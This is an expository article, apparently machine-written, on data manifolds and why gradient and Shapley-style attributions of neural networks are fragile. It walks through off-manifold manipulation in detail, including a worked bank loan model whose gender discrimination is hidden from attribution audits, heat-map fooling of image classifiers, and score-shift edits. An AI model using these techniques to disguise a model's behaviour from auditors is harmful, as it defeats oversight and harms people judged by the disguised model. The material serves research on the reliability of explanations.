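# Data manifolds, off-manifold directions and the fragility of neural-network explanations

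## Attributions, the data manifold and what it means for an explanation to be fragile

A feature attribution, or attribution for short, explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for its part in the prediction. In an image classifier, the features are pixel values, and the numbers form a heat map over the picture. In a bank's credit model, the features might be income, age and existing debt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, treats an attribution as a vector with one entry per feature.

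People want attributions because large models are hard to interpret. A bank that has turned down a loan application could use an attribution to show that the decision was based on the applicant's finances and not on gender. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) use this example to warn that the bank could also alter a model that discriminates so that its attributions show no sign of this, while its decisions on real applicants stay the same. This is possible because realistic inputs fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. Training constrains the model mainly there, but many attribution methods also depend on how the model behaves elsewhere.

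### Differentiating the model, or removing features

An input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_D)$ has $D$ features, and $f(x)$ is the model's raw score for the class of interest, before the last step turns scores into probabilities.

One family of methods differentiates the model. The gradient explanation is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, so it measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value, $x_i \, \partial f/\partial x_i$, which for a linear model is exactly what that feature contributes to the score. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, often an all-black image, and averages the derivatives along the straight line from there to $x$:

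$$\phi_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x})\big)\,dt .$$

These numbers add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise added.

The other family removes features and watches the output. LIME hides random subsets of the features (patches of an image, say), records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies that stay close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features, and each one receives the average change in output when it joins the features already present, over all orders of joining:

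$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(D-|S|-1)!}{D!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all features and $S$ is a subset that leaves out feature $i$. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. A model normally needs all its inputs, so the missing features have to be filled in. A marginal value function fills them in without regard to the known features, for instance with values from other people in the dataset. A conditional value function uses their distribution given the known features, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. As Sarpong and Commey stress, the two lead to different Shapley values when features depend on one another, which they nearly always do in practice.

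The same survey illustrates these definitions with the toy function $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients from the baseline $(0,0)$ gives each feature $1/2$. From the baseline $(1,0)$ it gives $(0,1)$, since only the second feature changes along the path. The plain gradient is $(1,1)$. Each of these results is correct for the comparison it is based on. Shapley values with missing features set to zero also give $(1/2, 1/2)$, but computing them requires running the model on $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the two features are equal in all real data, the attribution depends partly on the model's output for two inputs that never occur.

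### The data manifold and its directions

"Inputs that never occur" needs a more exact meaning. Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, use a collection of painted faces as an example. Each image consists of about three million numbers, but it can vary realistically in only a few ways: the style of painting, the shape of the nose or jaw, the background, and the clothes. They picture the faces as points on the surface of a ring-shaped tube in three-dimensional space. Moving along the surface gradually changes one face into another, while a straight line between the same two points passes through empty space, where the images need not be faces.

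The surface in this picture is the data manifold, a subset $M$ of the input space $\mathbb{R}^D$ that looks, near any of its points, like a smoothly bent piece of an ordinary space of lower dimension $d$. At a point $x$ on the manifold, there are $d$ independent directions in which a very small step stays on it. These tangent directions span the tangent space at $x$. The remaining $D-d$ directions, perpendicular to these, are the off-manifold directions. The projection $P$ keeps the tangent part of a vector and removes the rest, so any attribution $a$ splits uniquely into a tangent part $Pa$ and an off-manifold part $a - Pa$. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are $d$ mutually perpendicular tangent vectors of length one, then $P = UU^\top$.

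Two thermometers in the same room that always agree give a simple example. The input has two features, $D = 2$, but every real reading lies on the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$, so $d = 1$. The tangent direction is $(1,1)$, since both readings rise when the room gets warmer. The off-manifold direction is $(1,-1)$, where one reading rises while the other falls, which never happens. Projection onto the tangent direction replaces both entries of a vector with their average. A model that outputs the first thermometer's reading has the gradient $(1,0)$, which splits into a tangent part $(1/2, 1/2)$ and an off-manifold part $(1/2, -1/2)$.

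Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, condense the split into one number, the length of the tangent part divided by the length of the whole attribution:

$$\text{tangential fraction} = \frac{\lVert Pa\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert}.$$

It is 1 for an attribution that lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 for one at right angles to it. For the gradient $(1,0)$ in the thermometer example it is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

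That sounds high, but chance alone would produce about as much. Take a vector of length one that points in a random direction, and turn the coordinate axes so that the first $d$ of them lie in the tangent space. No axis is special, so the square of each coordinate averages $1/D$, and the squares of the first $d$ coordinates add up to $d/D$ on average. The tangential fraction is the square root of that sum, so its typical size is

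$$\sqrt{d/D}.$$

For a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space, the random baseline is 0.71. Bordt and colleagues generated one of their test sets, 32 by 32 pixel images of handwritten digits, from a model with 10 adjustable numbers. This gives $d = 10$ and $D = 1024$, and a random baseline of about 0.1. When they enlarged the same images to 256 by 256 pixels, the manifold still had 10 dimensions, but the baseline fell to 0.012. An attribution has a systematic relation to the data only if its tangential fraction is clearly above this baseline, so a fraction such as 0.3 can't be interpreted without knowing $d$ and $D$.

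### How good is the evidence for low dimension?

The value of $d$ is known by construction for the generated digits but unknown for photographs. The manifold hypothesis, the claim that real data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, is still an assumption. In its favour, randomly chosen pixels almost never form a recognisable picture, and every picture has close variants (slightly brighter or slightly lower in contrast) that are also pictures.

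Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tried to measure the dimension. On a $d$-dimensional surface the number of data points within a distance $r$ of a given point grows roughly like $r^d$, so the distances to a point's nearest neighbours carry information about $d$. With $T_j$ for the distance to the $j$-th neighbour, the estimate at one point from $k$ neighbours is

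$$\hat d = \Big[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\Big]^{-1}.$$

They estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they estimated 26 to 43, although each image has 150,528 pixel values. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs using only 10 free parameters, and the estimates settled near 10.

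That check was too easy, because later work found that nearest-neighbour estimates fall far short when the true dimension is high. In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) built artificial images whose manifold has exactly 100 dimensions, and the nearest-neighbour method gave estimates between 34 and 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Very close to the manifold, the network's correction to a noisy image points straight back to the surface, so the corrections together span the off-manifold directions. Subtracting the number of these directions from $D$ gives the manifold's dimension. This method gave estimates of 98 and 100 on the artificial images. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, whereas the nearest-neighbour estimate for the whole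 set was 13 or 14.

The higher figures have some independent support. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a small number of values and then reconstruct it, and found that the reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 13 values. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar estimate for MNIST, but it used nearly the same procedure, so the agreement is better evidence that the estimate is repeatable than that it is accurate. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) confirms that the shortfall of nearest-neighbour estimates grows drastically with the true dimension, and describes the manifold hypothesis as still debated.

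Dimension estimates from diffusion models can also be inaccurate. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025), in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, compared several estimators on surfaces of known dimension. On a 128-dimensional surface, two nearest-neighbour estimators were off by 78 to 85 dimensions on average, while an estimator based on a diffusion model's denoising error was off by less than 5. On a 32-dimensional torus, the nearest-neighbour estimators did better, with errors of 3 to 5, while the denoising estimator's errors ranged from 4 to 29, depending on the network and the noise level.

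The 2021 numbers are therefore best read as lower bounds. Even 152 dimensions is well below the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so $d$ is still smaller than $D$. It is less certain that $d$ is much smaller, and this affects the random baseline, which is 0.13 with 13 dimensions out of 784 and 0.44 with 152.

A single $d$ for a whole dataset is also a simplification. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that image data form several separate manifolds with different dimensions. For example, you can deform any handwritten 2 into any other through a series of 2s, but deforming a 2 into an 8 produces shapes in between that are neither. They found that image generators trained on one class each mostly beat a single generator with the same computing budget, and that estimated dimensions vary between classes in most of the datasets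 they examined. This changes little for attributions, because tangent and off-manifold directions are defined separately at each point.

### Noise and categories

Two real thermometers usually differ by a fraction of a degree, so their readings form a narrow band around the diagonal. *Implicit score matching meets denoising score matching* (2025) models data similarly, as a point on a low-dimensional surface plus a little random noise in every direction. With this noise, every point in the plane is possible, but the probability density falls steeply away from the diagonal. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the density at a distance of $3\sigma$ is about one hundredth of its value on the diagonal. For noisy data, then, "off the manifold" means "in a low-density region".

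Density and manifold are not interchangeable, however. If data lie exactly on a manifold, they have no ordinary density in the full space, and *Rao-Blackwellized Score Matching on Manifolds* (2026) notes that the gradient of the log-density is then undefined there. Some noise has to be present, or someone has to add it, before one can speak of density falling away from the surface. The measured dimension depends on noise too. In the analysis by Yeats and colleagues, data with a thickness $\hat\sigma$ around the manifold, probed with added noise of size $\sigma$, give a denoising error of at least

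$$d + (D-d)\,\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\hat\sigma^2}.$$

This error is their estimate of the dimension. If the probe is as small as the thickness, half of the off-manifold directions count as dimensions of the data. With a much coarser probe, almost none do, although a probe that is too coarse is affected by the curvature of the surface.

The manifold picture needs a further adjustment for categorical features. A medical record may have one column for sex and another for pregnancy. There is no small step from "yes" to "no", so there are no tangent directions, and the projection $P$ and the tangential fraction have no counterpart. Some combinations, such as "male, pregnant", are still absent from the data. Sarpong and Commey call an altered input "off-manifold" if it leaves the support of the data distribution, roughly the set of inputs that can occur. This definition works for categories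 as well as pixels, and it also covers methods that remove features.

### Three kinds of fragility

An explanation is fragile if it can change greatly while everything a user would check stays the same. What changes and who changes it both matter.

In model manipulation, an adversary alters the model so that it gives the same outputs as before on all realistic inputs, and so passes every test on held-out data, but has different attributions. In the thermometer example, a model that uses only the first instrument and one that uses only the second give the same output for every reading that can occur, but their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ respectively. Anders and colleagues prove that, for several attribution methods, any classifier whose data lie on a low-dimensional manifold can be manipulated in this way. The bank in their loan example is this kind of adversary, because it owns the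 model and chooses what to publish.

In input manipulation, an adversary changes an image by an amount too small to notice, without changing the model. The predicted class and its score hardly change, but the heat map changes completely. The adversary needs control over an input but no access to the model's training. Unconstrained off-manifold gradients do not by themselves explain this effect, because the gradient has to differ between two neighbouring points of the same fixed function, which depends on the function's curvature.

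The remaining kind of fragility can arise without an adversary. Suppose the same network is trained twice on the same data, from different random starting weights, and reaches the same accuracy both times. If the two trained networks give different attributions for the same input, at least part of each attribution comes from chance in the training run. Bordt and colleagues show that good performance on new data does not by itself align a network's gradients with the data manifold. This result allows for such differences between runs but does not measure them. Differing attributions are not always a fault of the explanation. The two networks may have learned to rely on different features, like the two models that read different thermometers, and identical attributions would then be misleading.

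## Why the data leave off-manifold gradients undetermined

Suppose two models $f$ and $\tilde f$ give the same score at every point of the data manifold $M$. Part of their gradients must then agree. Take a curve $\gamma(t)$ that stays on $M$ and passes through $x$ at $t=0$ with velocity $v$. Since $f(\gamma(t)) = \tilde f(\gamma(t))$ for every $t$, both sides have the same derivative at $t=0$, and the chain rule gives

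$$\nabla f(x)\cdot v = \nabla \tilde f(x)\cdot v .$$

Every tangent direction is the velocity of some curve like this, so $P\nabla f(x) = P\nabla\tilde f(x)$. No curve on $M$ has an off-manifold velocity, so this argument does not constrain the rest of the gradient. Anders and colleagues prove that for any smooth choice of off-manifold derivatives, some model has exactly those derivatives and still agrees with $f$ everywhere on $M$. If $d$ is much smaller than $D$, agreement on $M$ therefore leaves most of the gradient undetermined.

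### Flat data

The proof is short when the data lie on a flat surface, such as a line or a plane. Let $n_1, \dots, n_{D-d}$ be mutually perpendicular off-manifold vectors of length one. Every real input then satisfies the equations $n_i\cdot x = b_i$ for some fixed numbers $b_i$. Now define

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{D-d} \lambda_i\,(n_i\cdot x - b_i).$$

Each bracket is zero at every real input, so the two models have the same scores there, but the manipulated model's gradient is $\nabla f + \sum_i \lambda_i n_i$. Because the vectors $n_i$ span all the off-manifold directions, the $\lambda_i$ can be chosen to give the gradient any off-manifold part. To imitate a target explanation $h$, the manipulator sets $\lambda_i = n_i\cdot(h - \nabla f)$, and the gradient becomes $P\nabla f + (h - Ph)$.

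Anders and colleagues write this out for logistic regression, where the score is $w\cdot x + c$ and the gradient is the constant vector $w$. The same method works for any smooth $f$, and the target can differ from input to input. If the $\lambda_i$ depend on $x$, the product rule adds terms containing $\nabla\lambda_i$, but each of these terms has a bracketed factor that is zero on the data.

Ordinary training doesn't remove this ambiguity either. When gradient descent fits a linear model $w\cdot x$, each step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to $w$. If $n\cdot x = 0$ for all of those inputs, no step changes $n\cdot w$, so it keeps its initial value. With the two thermometers that always agree, a linear model needs weights that add up to 1 to output the room temperature. If training starts from the weights $(0.7, 0.1)$, it ends at $(0.8, 0.2)$, and if it starts from $(0.1, 0.7)$, it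 ends at $(0.2, 0.8)$. A little weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, would bring both close to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The data are equally compatible with all three pairs of weights, so the preference for equal weights would come from the weight decay.

### The loan example

Anders and colleagues use the flat case to disguise a bank's discriminatory model. The model initially has two features: gender, coded 1 for men and −1 for women, and income, scaled so that the highest income is 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. Income can add at most 0.1 to the score, so every man has a positive score and every woman a negative one. If the bank lends to applicants with positive scores, gender alone determines who gets a loan.

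The bank now adds the tax an applicant has paid as a third feature. With a flat tax rate, taxes $= 0.4\,\times$ income for everyone, so all real applicants lie on the plane $\hat w\cdot x = 0$ with $\hat w = (0,\,0.4,\,-1)$. (This $\hat w$ does not have length one, but only its direction matters here.) The original weights in three features are $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$. Adding $1000\,\hat w$ gives

$$(0.9,\;0.1 + 400,\;-1000) = (0.9,\;400.1,\;-1000).$$

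For a woman with an income of 0.5, and therefore taxes of 0.2, the two models compare as follows.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Gradient, manipulated model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | |
| Input times gradient, original | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Input times gradient, manipulated | −0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | −0.85 |

The score is −0.85 both times, and the same cancellation happens for every applicant who pays 40 percent tax. Heat maps and bar charts usually show relative sizes, so Anders and colleagues scale each attribution so that its absolute values add up to 1. On that scale, gender makes up 90 percent of the original gradient and about 0.06 percent of the manipulated one. An applicant who saw a chart of the manipulated gradient would conclude that the bank had based her score on her finances.

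The gender weight is still 0.9. The bank has hidden it behind two huge numbers that cancel, but an auditor who looked at the unscaled weights could still find it. A nonlinear model could remove even this trace. Adding $-0.45\,(x_g^3 - x_g)$ to the score, where $x_g$ is the gender feature, changes nothing at $x_g = 1$ or $x_g = -1$. But the added term's derivative is −0.9 at both values, so the gradient entry for gender becomes zero while the model discriminates as before. Because no applicant has a gender code between −1 and 1, the data leave this derivative undetermined too.

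Real tax payments also depend on allowances and rounding, which makes the large weights risky for the bank. If an applicant's taxes were 0.001 below 0.4 times her income on this scale, the manipulated score would rise by 1, enough to turn a score of −0.85 into an approval. With a multiplier of 10 instead of 1000, the same discrepancy would raise the score by 0.01, but gender would then make up 6 percent of the gradient. The noisier the data, the less a manipulator can exaggerate the off-manifold part without changing predictions. Anders and colleagues don't test this trade-off. They call the example oversimplified, and they generated artificial applicants because the licences of the two credit datasets they first used did not allow publication.

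The word "fairwashing" in their title comes from *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019), which describes a different trick. The company leaves its unfair model alone, searches for a simple list of if-then rules that imitates most of the model's decisions but looks fairer, and presents the rules as the explanation. An auditor with access to the model could catch some of this by checking where the rules and the model disagree. In the loan example, the auditor gets the misleading result even though she computes the attribution herself with the standard method.

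### Curved manifolds and the gluing of local pieces

The same idea works when the data lie on the unit circle in the plane. Let the model output the first feature, $f(x) = x_1$. Adding $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)$ changes no output on the circle, because the term in parentheses is zero there. But it adds $\kappa\,(x_1, x_2)$, a vector that points straight out from the circle, to the gradient. At the point $(0,1)$, the gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, \kappa)$, so with $\kappa = 10$ the second feature seems ten times as important as the first.

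A circle has a convenient equation, but a general manifold may not, so Anders and colleagues build the new function from local pieces. Near any point $p$ of $M$, a smooth change of coordinates flattens the manifold. The new coordinates are $u = (u_1,\dots,u_d)$ along the manifold and $s = (s_{d+1},\dots,s_D)$ away from it, so that $M$ is the set where $s = 0$. In this patch, define

$$F_p(u, s) = f(u) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} v_i(u)\,s_i ,$$

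where the $v_i$ are the off-manifold derivatives that the manipulator wants. This is the flat construction again, with $s_i$ in place of the bracket $n_i\cdot x - b_i$. On $M$ the sum vanishes, the derivative with respect to $s_i$ is $v_i$, and the derivatives along the manifold are those of $f$.

Two neighbouring pieces agree on $M$, but they usually differ away from it, and a sudden switch from one to the other would leave a jump. A partition of unity solves this. It is a family of smooth, non-negative weights $\psi_p$, each equal to zero outside its own patch, that add up to 1 at every point. One extra patch covers the space away from $M$, and there the new function can be zero. The weighted average $F = \sum_p \psi_p F_p$ is smooth and equals $f$ on $M$, since all the pieces do. Its gradient is

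$$\nabla F = \sum_p \psi_p \nabla F_p + \sum_p F_p \nabla\psi_p .$$

On $M$, the first sum is an average of gradients that all have the desired values. The second sum is zero there because every $F_p$ equals $f$, which gives $f\,\nabla\big(\sum_p \psi_p\big) = f\,\nabla 1 = 0$. The blending therefore introduces no error on the manifold. The proof requires $M$ to be closed, meaning that it contains its limit points, because otherwise the space away from $M$ could not serve as a patch.

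Anders and colleagues could not find the theorem in the literature, but they suspect that differential geometers would consider it obvious. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists. Experiments are needed to show whether a network of a given size can represent that function and whether training can find it.

### How close a manipulator can get to a chosen explanation

The off-manifold part of the gradient can match a target $h$ exactly, while the tangent part has to stay at $P\nabla f$. The mean squared error per feature can therefore never fall below

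$$\frac{1}{D}\,\lVert P(\nabla f - h)\rVert^2 ,$$

and the extension theorem provides a model that reaches this value.

Anders and colleagues state a simpler bound, $d/D$. They first rescale the model's gradient and the target so that all components lie between −0.5 and 0.5, arguing that only relative sizes matter in an explanation. Two such components differ by at most 1. Only the $d$ tangent components can differ, so the squared differences add up to at most $d$, and dividing by $D$ gives the bound. However, the proof uses components in coordinates adapted to the manifold, with the first $d$ along it and the others away from it, rather than pixels.

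A simple case shows why the difference matters. Take images with 100 pixels that vary only in overall brightness, so that $d = 1$, $D = 100$ and the tangent direction has the same entry at every pixel. Let the model's gradient be 0.5 at every pixel and the target −0.5 at every pixel. Both vectors lie in the tangent space, so no manipulation helps, and the error is 1, a hundred times $d/D$. In adapted coordinates, the gradient has a single nonzero component of size 5, which exceeds the assumed limit of 0.5. Rescaling both vectors to respect the limit shrinks the pixel entries to 0.05 and −0.05. The error is then 0.01, exactly the theorem's bound, but the explanation is still the opposite of the target.

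The error is easier to interpret relative to the target's squared length. If the target has no special alignment with the tangent space, its tangent part has about $d/D$ of that squared length. If the same holds for the model's gradient and the two vectors are equally long, the part of the error that no manipulator can remove is about $2d/D$ of the target's squared length. For MNIST digits, that is about 8 percent if the manifold has 30 dimensions, the number Anders and colleagues use, and 39 percent if it has 152, the diffusion-model estimate for the digit 9.

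A manipulator can do better by exaggerating the off-manifold part of the gradient, as the bank does with its multiplier of 1000. If that part is very large, the original tangent part hardly matters once the heat map has been rescaled, and the gradient's direction approaches that of $h - Ph$. Its cosine similarity to the target (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) then approaches $\sqrt{1-\tau^2}$, where $\tau$ is the target's own tangential fraction. For a randomly chosen target, this limit is about 0.98 with 30 dimensions and still 0.90 with 152. For a target inside the tangent space it is zero, so exaggeration doesn't help. Manipulation therefore doesn't require an extremely thin manifold, but some targets can't be reached however thin the manifold is.

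Heat maps that show only absolute values are even easier to manipulate. In the brightness example, a checkerboard of 0.5 and −0.5 is perpendicular to the tangent vector, but the absolute values of both form uniform maps.

### Manipulated image classifiers

For real images nobody knows the equations of the manifold, so Anders and colleagues approximate the manipulated model by training. They start from a trained network $g$ and adjust a copy $\tilde g$ to minimise

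$$\sum_{i}\lVert g(x_i) - \tilde g(x_i)\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i \lVert h_{\tilde g}(x_i) - h\rVert^2$$

over the training images. The first term keeps the scores the same, and the second pulls every explanation towards the target $h$, with $\gamma = 4$ in most experiments. The target was a picture of the number 42, the same for every input.

They did this for small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small grey-scale pictures of clothes), and for the larger network VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. The attribution methods were the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it at each unit among that unit's inputs. Their theorem covers the gradient, input times gradient and one version of LRP that is identical to input times gradient in ReLU networks. Their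 evidence for Integrated Gradients is experimental.

On test images that the manipulated networks had never seen, the heat maps showed a 42. Their structural similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical images. Anders and colleagues put the change in accuracy at about 0.2 percent, which fits the two simpler datasets, where the largest drop was 0.24 percentage points. The manipulation clearly worked on CIFAR-10 too, but it preserved the predictions less well than the 0.2 percent figure suggests. Accuracy there fell from 92.47 percent to between 91.53 and 92.08 percent, depending on the attribution method, a loss of 0.4 to 0.9 points. The squared differences between the output probabilities were also several times larger than on MNIST.

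These experiments alone can't show that the changes were off-manifold, because the networks' outputs match only approximately and the true manifold is unknown. When Anders and colleagues projected the heat maps of the original and manipulated networks onto estimated tangent directions, the maps looked alike again, which is better evidence that the changes were off-manifold.

A year earlier, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had shown in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that such manipulation is possible on a much larger scale, though they offered no theory of why. They fine-tuned three networks already trained on ImageNet (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121), adding a penalty on the heat maps to the usual classification loss. In what they call passive fooling, the penalty makes the maps uninformative, for example by moving the heat to the edge of the picture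 or by suppressing the pixels that were originally most important. In active fooling, it makes the maps wrong in a specific way. They built images containing both an elephant and a fire engine, and trained the networks to swap the two heat maps, so that the one for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine.

Passive fooling mostly succeeded. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer and the gradients there. Moving the heat to the edge met Heo and colleagues' criterion for 82 to 97 percent of 10,000 validation images. With LRP, it worked for 83 to 88 percent on two of the networks and for 27 percent on DenseNet121. Active fooling depended more on the network. When Heo and colleagues trained VGG19 against LRP, about 95 percent of the explanations swapped. On DenseNet121 the rate never exceeded 4 percent, although they note that their threshold was strict and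 that some of its heat maps had visibly changed.

They describe the drop in accuracy as about 2 percentage points, but in the worst case it was 3.1 points, or about 1,500 more errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. These networks therefore don't agree on the data in the sense of the extension theorem. The classification loss favors correct labels but doesn't require the new scores to match the old ones, so part of the change in the heat maps may reflect a real change in how the networks classify.

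Heo and colleagues tested this possibility on one manipulated DenseNet121. They altered pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the score fell. With the order from the original heat maps, the score fell at almost the same rate in the original and manipulated networks. With the order from the manipulated heat maps, it fell more slowly than with a random order. The manipulated network apparently still relied on the same parts of the image, even though its heat maps highlighted other parts. The evidence is indirect, however, because images with altered pixels are unrealistic, and Sarpong and Commey warn that a network's output on such images is extrapolation.

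Heo and colleagues also tested a small version of the loan example on real data. They trained a classifier to predict income from census records, and LRP gave high importance to race and sex. Fine-tuning left the classifier's accuracy essentially unchanged but almost removed those two features from the explanation.

Some obvious defences failed. Adding random noise to the weights did not expose a manipulated network, and training a network to resist adversarial inputs did not protect its explanations. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, was harder to manipulate because producing a convincing false map lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses, by about 10 percentage points. But averaging is not a general solution. The manipulated loan model has the same gradient at every point, so SmoothGrad also returns $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$.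 In 2020 Slack and colleagues used the same freedom to manipulate explanations from LIME and Shapley values, methods that run the model directly on unrealistic inputs.

*DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes networks trained to produce false heatmaps that highlight the image's edges. These maps were made about as concentrated as those of earlier networks that had learned from saliency maps. The paper also criticises explaining a single class's score in isolation, a practice with a weakness unrelated to the data manifold.

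### A manipulation that needs no manifold

A classifier with $C$ classes computes a raw score $z_i(x)$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}} .$$

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that adding the same function $q(x)$ to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every possible input, realistic or not. The addition multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by $e^{q(x)}$, which cancels. But the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla q$, and $q$ can be any smooth function.

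In particular, $\nabla q$ can point along the manifold. If $q$ is ten times the average brightness of an image, brightness seems to matter a great deal for every class, although $q$ changes all the class scores equally and so has no effect on the decision. The argument about curves still holds, because it applies to models with equal scores on the manifold, and here only the probabilities are equal. "The same predictions" can mean equal scores or equal probabilities, and attributions are usually computed from the scores. This problem does not arise for the loan model, because it has a single score and each probability corresponds to exactly one value of that score.

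Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, carried out the manipulation without any training. In a VGG19 network already trained on ImageNet, they summed the activations in the upper-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. In their examples, the Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores moved to the upper-left corner, whether the picture showed a football or a dog, while the maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training wouldn't undo the edit, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and so its derivative with respect to the added term is exactly zero. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a numerical check of the underlying algebra. In 100 random reparameterisations that included a common shift of the scores, no probability moved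 by more than about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

Shifting every class score by the same amount can't explain much of the manipulation in Anders and colleagues' networks, because their training loss compares the scores and would penalise such a shift. Heo and colleagues used a loss that depends only on the probabilities, so their networks could have used such shifts, and it is unclear from the results how much they did. The experiments by Heo and colleagues are therefore stronger evidence that explanations are easy to manipulate than they are for the geometric account of why.

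Explaining probabilities seems the natural response, and Lerma and Lucas recommend it in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). The gradient of a probability is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{j} p_j\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_j),$$

and any common shift cancels in the differences. But if the network is 99.9 percent sure of class $c$, the other $p_j$ add up to 0.001 and the whole gradient is tiny. Srinivas and Fleuret make the same point about gradients of the loss, and add that noise left over from training can then dominate them. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested attributions on networks with a planted trigger, a small pattern that forces a certain prediction, so that the correct location was known. Attributions computed from the scores located the trigger better than those from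 the probabilities, with a smaller gap when there were more classes. The gradient of a difference between two scores, $z_c - z_j$, avoids both problems: the shift cancels, and the gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident. Its off-manifold part is still as free as before, since agreement on the data determines neither scores nor probabilities anywhere else.

### Agreement on a finite sample

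The extension theorem assumes that two models agree at every point of the manifold, whereas a test set checks only finitely many. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers models whose output is a linear function of learned features, as in the last layer of a neural network. It proves that if the feature vectors of all distinct test cases are linearly independent, adjusting the linear weights can change the prediction for any one case to any value without changing the others. A wide enough last layer meets this condition. Agreement on a sample therefore doesn't guarantee agreement at a new realistic input, let alone equal tangent derivatives.

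Even matching a function's values very closely everywhere does not determine its gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret add a rapidly oscillating term of the form $\varepsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$, but can change its derivative by $m\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, a change that no test would detect alters the derivative by up to 10, in tangent directions as well as off-manifold ones.

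A small ripple can change the tangent derivatives substantially only if it has strong curvature. If two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ along a long tangent line, and the second derivative of the difference is at most $L$, then their slopes along the line differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon L}$. For reasonably smooth models, close agreement on the data therefore approximately determines the tangent derivatives. It does not determine the off-manifold derivatives, however smooth the models are, because the term $\lambda\,(n\cdot x - b)$ changes them without adding curvature.

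Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a related conclusion without assuming a low-dimensional manifold. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the set of possible models to one that is less complex, meaning less able to fit random labels. If we know only that a model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the model can do anything a short distance away. Gradients become informative once both their size and the model's curvature are limited. In the loan example, a limit on curvature alone would not stop a manipulator, because the bank's model is linear and has zero curvature. Only a limit on the size of the gradient would rule out a weight of −1000.

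## How far the gradients of trained networks point off the manifold

In the loan example, the bank chose the off-manifold part of the gradient. In an ordinary network, the size of that part depends on the random starting weights and the training method. If it is large, most of a gradient explanation describes changes that never happen to real inputs, even when everyone involved is honest.

### What remains of the starting weights

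The linear thermometer model starts at $(0.7, 0.1)$ and ends at $(0.8, 0.2)$, and its off-manifold part stays at $(0.3, -0.3)$ however long gradient descent runs.

Weight decay removes this part gradually. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, each step multiplies all weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ and then adds a multiple of the data. The data contribute nothing in off-manifold directions, so after $T$ steps

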